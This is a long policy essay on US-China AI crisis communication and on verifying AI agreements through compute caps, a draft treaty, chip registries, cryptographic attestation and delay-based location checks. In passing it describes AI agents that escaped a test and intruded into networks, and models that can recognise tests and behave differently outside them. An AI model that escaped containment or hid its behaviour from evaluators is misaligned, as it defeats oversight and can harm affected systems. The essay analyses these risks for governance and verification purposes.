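A direct line would have helped more if the agents had moved on to a Chinese network. Defenders there would have seen hundreds of agents working together from American computers, which looks very much like a state attack. Al-Sayed's worst case is an agent that gets into another country's critical infrastructure or military command systems. She notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy suggests Washington might answer some non-nuclear strategic attacks, possibly including cyberattacks, with nuclear weapons. A message that the agents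 had escaped from a test would have given Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating.

Beijing would also have had reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same words. An early alert would be better evidence of an accident than a late one, since an attacker has little to gain from announcing an intrusion that the victim has not noticed. Details that the victim can check, such as which systems the agents entered, would also help Beijing judge the message.

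Sharing those details can expose secrets. An honest alert in July might have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge China rejected. Officials who believe that charge will be reluctant to describe a secret model to the Chinese government, even in an emergency.

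### Earlier lines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried typed text, although Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Writing gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistakes in translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

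The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. Otherwise, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. An AI alert would serve the same purpose, but a president might not know what caused an AI incident, whereas Johnson knew why the aircraft were there because his own armed forces were flying them.

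The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do more routine work. They are staffed around the clock and pass on the notices that arms control agreements require. In 2013 the United States and Russia added computer incidents to the centers' tasks, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any involvement. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. The link kept working, and Russia continued to announce missile launches under an older agreement.

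The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. Lim and Kok recall that when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Jiang Zemin took Bill Clinton's call only after a week, although the two presidents had had a hotline since 1998. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours while China held the 24 crew members. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

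Equipment does not explain these failures. The refusal in 2023 was openly political, and the delay in 1999 probably was too, since the presidents already had a line. The silence in 2001 is harder to explain, but Chinese officials may not have been allowed to speak until their leaders had settled on a position. If so, a duty officer with authority to confirm facts could have helped then, but no channel design would have changed the minister's mind in 2023. Chinese commanders do not always refuse calls. In October 2020, General Li Zuocheng took one from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, who assured him that the United States was not about to attack.

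In 1999 and 2023 China felt that the United States had wronged it, and it showed its anger by refusing to talk. An American AI system that damaged a Chinese network would create the same situation. This favours written alerts over telephone calls, because a duty officer can read and pass on a message even while the leaders are refusing to speak.

### Shared vulnerability and its limits

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up the channel before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. Sun proposes named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that officials could establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that such a mechanism would be easy to achieve.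 But he doubts whether the two governments will use it effectively, and he expects it to do little to reduce competition. Lim and Kok add that the plan has no role for private companies.

Sun is probably right about what it takes to open a line, and the history supports Harjani's doubt about what happens afterwards. Sun's procedures would help with confusion like that in 2001 but would not get an angry government to reply. Regular use might help a little. Daily test messages and reports of minor incidents every few weeks would give staff on both sides practice and make a sudden silence stand out.

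A civilian channel may also be too slow for the most dangerous cases. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals for a hotline on incidents with autonomous AI and for human control over major cyberattacks. American and Chinese security experts have asked for a dedicated military line, according to TechSpot, but neither government has publicly endorsed one. In the case of the Chinese ship, it was naval commanders who needed to talk. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces could cover such cases if both sides agreed to include AI.

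Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, without verification or enforcement, to make rivals more transparent to each other. A channel could make an agreement somewhat easier to keep. In the payoff example, a false-alarm rate of one in ten raised the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 33% to 40%. If questions asked over the channel resolved half of those alarms before anyone reacted, the required chance would fall to about 37%.

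But a channel cannot show that either government is following a rule such as the cap on training, because it carries only what the sender chooses to report. A government would send nothing if it were secretly training a model above the cap, if it had nothing to report, or if its companies had not told it about an incident.

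## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

Suppose Beijing used the incident channel to assure Washington that no Chinese company was training a dangerous model. American inspectors could not confirm this even with access to every data centre in China, because the two governments have not agreed on what makes a model dangerous or what an inspector should look for. Negotiators first have to turn the goal into a rule, then the rule into a claim about particular sites and dates, and then choose a test for that claim.

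### From a goal to a test

The table follows the example cap through these steps.

| Step | Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | No dangerous models | Nothing yet, but nobody can measure it |
| **Rule** | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP without approval | Dangerous models that need less compute, and misuse of models that already exist |
| **Claim** | No declared site carried out such a run between January and June | Undeclared sites, and runs spread over several sites |
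| **Test** | The site's records account for all its chips' working time, and samples of the records prove accurate | Violations that the samples miss or that the operator has disguised |

The rule departs furthest from the original promise, because it replaces danger with something easier to measure. States could in principle require international approval of a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions this as a possible ideal but uses training compute instead, because understanding of AI safety is still too poor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make the same substitution in a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training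 compute because a developer can estimate it beforehand, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Even a count of FLOP must be carefully defined. AI chips can also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers in the earlier example but about twice as fast to process. At half its top 8-bit speed, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in twelve days instead of a month. A developer might argue that each 8-bit operation should count as only half an operation. Scher and colleagues rule this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The rule also has to add up successive runs on the same model, or a developer could stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and start again the next day.

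The claim is also difficult to check because it is about something that did not happen. An operator can rephrase it as a full account of what did happen. A site with 1,000 chips has about 4.4 million chip-hours in half a year. If the operator lists workloads that fill all those hours, and inspectors find the list accurate, no time remains for a secret run. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives other examples of positive claims, such as that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools and wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, since some tools work for only one claim.

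The test must reveal more at larger sites. Sixteen H100s would need years to reach the cap, so counting them is almost enough. At a site as large as Horinger, inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing.

Negotiators also have to decide how large a violation the test may miss. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wanted checks that would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it. By that standard, inspectors could miss a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without much harm, but missing one of 10²⁶ would be a failure. The two governments could therefore accept some measurement error around the cap, as long as they agreed beforehand how much.

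### Five kinds of promise

A cap is only one of the promises the two governments might make. The ratings of intrusiveness in this table are judgements.

| Promise | What the other side must observe | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice of large training runs** | Whether each notice is accurate, and whether any large run went unannounced | Low for checking notices, high for finding missing ones |
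| **Safety tests before release** | Whether the tests were sound, and whether the released model is the one that passed | Medium, as testers need access to the model |
| **Cap on training compute** | How much training every large group of chips has done | High, as it requires records, equipment or inspectors inside data centres |
| **Limits on AI research** | What researchers and their AI systems are working on | Very high, as it extends to code, experiments and staff |
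| **Human control of military decisions** | Where the commands in weapons and headquarters come from | Highest, as the evidence is inside secret military systems |

A promise to give notice of training runs is the least demanding kind if neither side depends on getting every notice. Satellites can detect a missile launch whether or not the owner has announced it, but a data centre doing a training run looks from outside like any other busy data centre. To find unannounced runs, a government would need much the same monitoring as it would to check a cap. Harack and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease outbreaks, which states have not followed consistently during major emergencies.

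Safety tests before release would fit Bessent's agenda for the dialogue, but they would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind much of the Hugging Face intrusion. The results may also mislead because, as Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, evaluators lack techniques that work reliably on models able to recognise a test. Inspectors might confirm that a model passed every test without learning how it behaves outside testing.

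### Three ways to check a claim

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the US and China could check each other's promises. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary.

For the example cap, oversight could mean that people with authority examine a developer's conduct, for instance by auditing its records and questioning its engineers. With proof, the developer would provide evidence that others can check mathematically, such as a training log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. With infrastructure, the two governments would rely on the chips, cables and buildings themselves, perhaps with monitoring devices in the data centre.

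Each method has a weakness that another could cover. Auditors can start work soon, but a developer can deceive them. A mathematical proof about a log is hard to fake, but the log may leave out some chips. Equipment in the data center could reveal the missing chips, but somebody has to design it, install it and convince both governments that it is not a spying device. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries can agree on arrangements.

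Some Chinese experts are also asking for more than company statements. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, criticises American AI companies for presenting their own precautions as responsible stewardship, and calls instead for evaluation before release, tamper-evident records, cryptographic proof and outside tests that others can repeat. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly concludes that developers' reports on their own systems, which rules in the United States, China and the EU already call for, do not replace outside checks. This support for outside checks is encouraging for a future agreement, although it is easier to demand proof from another country's companies than from one's own.

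Harack and colleagues think states can already use existing hardware to verify deals to pool resources or share knowledge and, with some limits, deals to share chips or access to models. They think deals to jointly detect computing emergencies might be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They are more confident about verifying rules on what data centres compute, and describe two designs for doing so.

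Both designs begin with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a larger body of data, such as a model and its training code. The string reveals nothing about the data, but it won't match if the owner later produces different data. One design gets these commitments from security features that some leading AI chips already have, and the other from new devices in the data centre's network. In both designs, the owner later takes the data to a neutral data centre that the two governments have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, test whether it follows the rules and release only the result.

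Even the design that uses today's chips needs a neutral data centre that nobody has built, inspection of all the equipment, constant monitoring against tampering, and defences that can keep out a state's best hackers. The phrase "existing hardware" can therefore sound too hopeful, and these requirements help explain why Harack and colleagues rate rules on data centres as unverifiable today. They estimate that new network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but leave many questions open about cost and difficulty. New features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to add them and enough old chips would have to go out of use. Even then, nobody could confirm the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

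Mobile military systems remain especially hard to monitor in their analysis, because of both technical limits and political sensitivity. Inspectors can watch a data centre's cables and doors because it stays in one place, but a drone moves out of their sight, may lose contact with its base, and can receive new software in the field. A device that reported on the drone's computer could also reveal the drone's location and how well it worked.

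### The Shenzhen understanding

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how difficult it would be to check even a narrow version of this promise. Military AI is often too complex for an inspector to understand, a running algorithm leaves no visible trace, and armed forces keep their software secret.

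Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the part of a weapon relevant to the rule. The owner of an armed drone would open its firing controls to inspectors as a "verification zone" and keep the rest closed, including the operating system. The inspectors would trace where firing commands can come from. The drone passes if commands can come only from a human operator through parts open to inspection. It fails if a command can come from a closed part, because inspectors have to assume that an AI might have sent it. To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved code or attach a sensor that picks up the faint radiation electronics give off while running. Mittelsteadt presents these methods as possibilities that engineers still have to develop.

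They might eventually support a promise that a certain type of drone cannot fire without an operator's command. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is much broader. Military decisions also include interpreting intelligence and choosing targets, and many of them happen at headquarters, where there may be no firing control to inspect.

The word "involved" is also a problem. An inspector can trace a command to a button, but can't tell whether the officer who pressed it had ten seconds or ten minutes to decide, or ever rejects the machine's advice. Humans were involved when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, but aircraft still took off because of a chatbot's false claim.

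Nobody could verify the understanding as it stands. The governments could make a small part of it checkable by publishing a text that names the weapons and decisions it covers. But they would still have to show each other their firing controls, and either could change the software once a war began. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) sees a similar difficulty with commitments on AI and nuclear weapons, because the systems are too sensitive for governments to reveal much about them.

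### A draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than anything on the official agenda. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they believe could kill everyone. Their proposal is still useful to negotiators who do not share that fear, because it shows how many definitions and powers a cap would require. It sets these main limits:

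| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Training below 10²² FLOP** | No report or approval |
| **Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Advance report with code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| **Training above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| **Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned |
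| **Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents** | Only at declared sites open to monitoring |

The limit on groups of chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore carry out a run that required a report, but would need two years to carry out one large enough to be banned.

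By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about three times that amount. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them. Its separate limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

The draft has fifteen articles. Article I bans superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the practical duties are in Articles IV to IX. These would require countries to keep to the training limits, move larger groups of chips to declared sites within 120 days, let monitors into chip factories and data centres, and restrict AI research. Article III creates a technical body to run the system and an Executive Council above it, with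 the United States and China as the first members. The remaining articles cover intelligence and inspections, disputes, action against violators (including military force as a last resort), tests of permitted models, amendments and withdrawal.

Because monitoring tools are currently lacking, Article VII requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing. This would make the cap enforceable at declared sites sooner than Harack and colleagues expect, but at an enormous cost to companies that use those chips to serve customers.

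A more serious flaw is that a short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires consensus on the Executive Council, so Washington or Beijing could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the technical body learns. An American government that suspected a secret Chinese site would then have evidence but no right to inspect the site.

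### What a compute cap misses

The main objection to any such cap is that compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and the draft treaty would no longer require it to report the run. Progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time per question, which a cap on training does not count.

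One reply is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test models from permitted training runs to measure how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be. The body's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated cap in place by refusing to approve the change. Thresholds also cannot keep falling forever, because the rules would eventually cover ordinary computers that no government could or should monitor.

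Harack and colleagues expect monitoring of chips to stay useful even if AI methods change, because every method needs hardware. But this doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit. A cap might work better as a trigger for closer examination than as a line between safe and dangerous models. The draft treaty takes roughly this approach to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. In the later paper, Scher lists 28 methods that could be used to verify this restriction. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations known to have the relevant skills, five target the use of declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

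Small experiments are the main difficulty. According to a study Scher cites, developers worked out around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Work on that scale would fall below the draft treaty's limits on both chips and training. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know whether a method works at scale will need more chips, which will make them easier to notice.

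Scher proposes that reviewers at monitored sites compare all training code with a list of known methods and ask about anything unfamiliar. This could help expose a secret team with a new method, because the team would want to try it on a large group of chips, and under the treaty most large groups would be at monitored sites. AI could do the first reading, so inspectors would see only suspicious passages, rather than a company's whole codebase. An unexplained improvement in a country's models would be another warning sign, since neither compute nor methods should have been advancing.

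These checks depend on a definition of forbidden research, which Scher leaves to others to write. That would be hard, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to avoid illegal projects, but calls the figure speculative.

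Some people want to slow AI research without banning it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to develop guidelines on rapid gains in AI abilities and prepare ways to verify compliance with them.

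Automation makes a limit on research both more important and harder to check. A secret project that employs hundreds of scientists could be exposed by a defector or an indiscreet remark, but one that relies on AI systems needs far fewer people. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because, once AI can do the research, a hidden project needs only compute.

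## Counting AI chips and confirming where they are

The second clause of the example agreement requires each state to declare all its AI chips. To check a declaration, the other government needs its own estimate of how many chips that state should have. A registry that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction could provide one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

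### From factory to scrap

Companies already write down much of what a registry would need, because they have to pay suppliers and bill customers.

| Step | What a registry could record | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | Wafers processed and working processors per wafer | TSMC for most designs, SMIC for Huawei's |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | Memory stacks sold, and to whom | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, plus Chinese makers |
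| **Packaging** | Identity of each finished chip | TSMC and a few specialist firms |
| **Server assembly** | Which chips are in which server | Server makers such as Foxconn and Super Micro |
| **Sale** | Buyer, parent company and destination | Chip designer, distributors and customs |
| **Installation** | Site, date and operator | Data centre operator |
| **Resale** | New owner and new site | Buyer and seller, often nobody else |
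| **Destruction** | Evidence that the chip cannot run again | Owner or recycler |

Factories make processors on silicon wafers, discs 30 centimetres across with room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough. Memory makers sell this in stacks, and an H100 uses five. In packaging, a factory mounts the processor and the stacks on a common base. Packaging is a good time to create the chip's entry because this step produces a working AI chip, which can then be shipped anywhere.

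Inspectors could also compare one company's records with another's. Each H100 uses five stacks of memory, so if memory makers deliver 500,000 stacks, the packaging factory should produce about 100,000 chips. Secretly diverting 1,000 chips would leave 5,000 stacks unaccounted for. But if the factory normally spoils 2% of its stacks, that is 10,000, enough to hide the diversion. The registry would therefore have to include rejects, and someone would have to watch the factory destroy them.

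The early steps are the easiest to monitor because few companies can carry them out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging. They add that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. They expect tracking from the factory onwards to work with today's technology. If it failed, governments could stop production at any factory they could not track, and a secret factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build at present.

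They leave aside considerable legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Of the five companies, only Micron is American and none is Chinese, so the United States and China would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would object to treating Taiwan's government as a party to an agreement.

A supplier's records may also list the wrong customer. In 2024 analysts found processors from TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the processors for another Chinese design company.

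Most of this foreign data is of little use for estimating Huawei's current production. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend processors in China on older lithography machines. Their memory comes from foreign stocks and, increasingly, Chinese suppliers. ASML knows how many of the older machines it has sold to China, but the same machines also make processors for phones and cars. China would have to declare its wafers, memory stacks and packaged chips, and inspectors would have to cross-check those figures inside Chinese factories. Otherwise Washington would have only outside estimates of Huawei's sales.

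AI servers usually hold eight chips, so the 1,000 chips in the example would fit into 125 servers. Records become patchy once a server leaves the factory. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the US government require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This registry of exports would not cover chips that never leave the United States, which are the ones Beijing would most want to count.

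If 3% of a country's one million registered AI chips fail each year, 30,000 leave the registry. Unless inspectors check the discarded chips, an owner could report 1,000 working chips as broken and move them to a warehouse.

### What outsiders can count today

No such registry exists, so the best public figures are estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small companies that Epoch AI can name and some unknown.

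Koopmanschap and Barten call these figures numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so an inspector might find only 435 chips in a room that holds 1,000 H100-equivalents.

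The estimates rest on company disclosures and the work of market analysts, and can be far off. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to the world total, which had been too high by around 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category of other owners. The error was a thousand times as large as the group of chips that could break the example cap in a month.

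Outside estimates are still good enough to expose a blatantly false declaration. If China declared 500,000 H100-equivalents, American officials could ask about the other 600,000 included in those estimates. But they could not detect a shortfall of 1,000, which is less than 0.1% of the Chinese total. China could check the American total more easily, because five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute and publish accounts.

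Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for the largest sites. A registry that starts at the factory would help with new chips, but states would have to declare existing ones, and inspectors would have to search for any that a state left out.

### Lost after the sale

American export rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, so smugglers have already tried most ways of evading paperwork checks. The Wire China reported that in one case workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with ones for "SANDKYAN", a meaningless brand name. Other buyers hide a few restricted chips in large orders. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips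 in seven months through contracts worth millions of dollars. If those chips matched the H100, they would need about 18 months to reach the example cap.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, involves far larger numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes for checks (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in 2025. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that is almost 16,000 chips. If Nvidia really had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the chips must have come through other companies, and Huang blamed such leaks on his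 "customer's customer's customer".

The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist in November (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*). On December 8, prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging for the servers to be shipped to China. They accuse Shao of conspiring with two men they had already charged, one of them a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia in these charges (Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*), and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

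*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Treaty inspectors who only count boxes and read labels can miss this kind of fraud, so they need a way to test the chips themselves.

### Chips that can identify themselves

Leading AI chips already have a device key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds in and that is never supposed to leave the chip. The manufacturer also issues a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature. A replica server would fail this test, and changing the labels would not affect the result. The inspector has to send a new number each time, or the owner could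 reuse a recorded answer.

The second feature is signed firmware. Firmware is the basic software that starts and controls a chip. The chip loads only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, so an owner cannot simply install a version that reports false information.

In attestation, the chip signs a statement containing its identity and a fingerprint of the firmware it is running. The inspector compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version and looks up the identity in the registry.

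These features protect much better against smugglers than against governments. A state laboratory might extract a device key by taking a chip apart. A manufacturer under its government's control could skip that step by putting the same key into two chips, registering one and sending the other to a secret site. The United States would worry about Huawei doing this, and China about Nvidia. An agreement would probably require inspectors from the other side to be present when the factory creates the keys.

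Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, since they are unlikely to get chips that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, to show whether someone has opened a container rather than to prevent it.

Chips could also require licences that expire. Each licence would allow a limited amount of computation, after which the chip would slow down or stop unless it received a new licence signed by an authority. A smuggled chip would work only until its licence ran out, even if nobody ever found it.

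Ansari describes a design that would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would check the licence separately and could switch off a part that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The chip therefore has room for the blocks, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough chips have such features.

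Licences would also create a political problem that attestation does not, because whoever issued them could shut down the other country's data centres by refusing to renew its licences. If each government issued licences for its own chips, neither could do this to the other, but the licences would no longer protect against a government that wanted to break the agreement.

### Distance from delay

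An attestation shows which chip has answered, and the time the answer takes can show roughly where the chip is. A server in a known place sends the random number and starts a clock. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip is limited by:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

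If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The actual distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight, routers delay the signal, and the chip needs time to sign.

This method works because a chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing cannot reply to a server in Singapore over fibre in less than 45 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is within 500 km of Singapore and therefore not in China. Passing the signal through a computer in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the request and the signed reply would still have to travel to Beijing and back. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip has to be in the area where all the circles overlap.

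A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to reply could be in Beijing, or it could be next door to the server on a congested network. The verifier would have to repeat the test and could not treat one slow reply as a sign of cheating.

A determined opponent could beat the figure of 200 km per millisecond, because radio signals and laser signals between satellites travel at about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a chip 1,500 km away could answer within 10 milliseconds. A cautious government would use the higher speed. It should also subtract the chip's signing time only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster. If signing takes at least 4 of the 10 milliseconds, only 6 are left for travel and the fibre limit shrinks to 600 km.

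Even a perfect measurement can leave a chip's location uncertain over a large area. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, or a third of the area of China. That may be precise enough to enforce an export ban, which only requires knowing whether the chip is in China. Under the example agreement, Washington would want to know whether a Chinese chip was in its declared data centre or in a warehouse 300 km away. A server inside the data centre could narrow the circle, but then a few milliseconds of signing time would affect the measurement more than the distance would.

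The result also applies only to the moment of the reply. The owner could move the chip the next day, and someone who extracted its key could use it to reply from a different machine. A chip that does not reply may be broken, in storage, on a network without an outside connection, or in a secret project. Both governments would also have to trust the server's clock and its stated position.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar lists delay measurements among the checks that could be in use within about a year, but notes that they reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. Avellar would use them as a cheap first check, followed by a video tour or a visit if something looked wrong. A video tour is weaker evidence than a visit, because the owner could stage it or use AI to fake it. Avellar also sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that an international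 AI agreement could later use.

### Location checks in practice

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can estimate where its chips are by combining attestation with the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Blackwell chips are the first to be supported. Customers choose whether to install it. An honest company can use it to show that its chips are where it says they are, but a smuggler would not install it.

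The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced American chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose the mechanism, such as location signals or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners can prepare for periodic visits and argues that inspections should be random or at short notice. The objection is reasonable, since owners could use the time to set up replica servers.

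The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's own software supports his account of the basic technique, but a compulsory system would also have to work when owners try to defeat it.

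The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

If the act passes, engineers will learn how well location checks work on a large scale. But it covers only American chips in other countries. China would get no information about the far larger number of chips in the United States, and Washington would get none about Huawei's chips.

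### A known place and an unknown user

A chip can remain at its registered location while someone in another country uses it remotely. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in third countries, which American rules generally allowed. Epoch AI excludes these chips from its smuggling estimates because they aren't moved into China.

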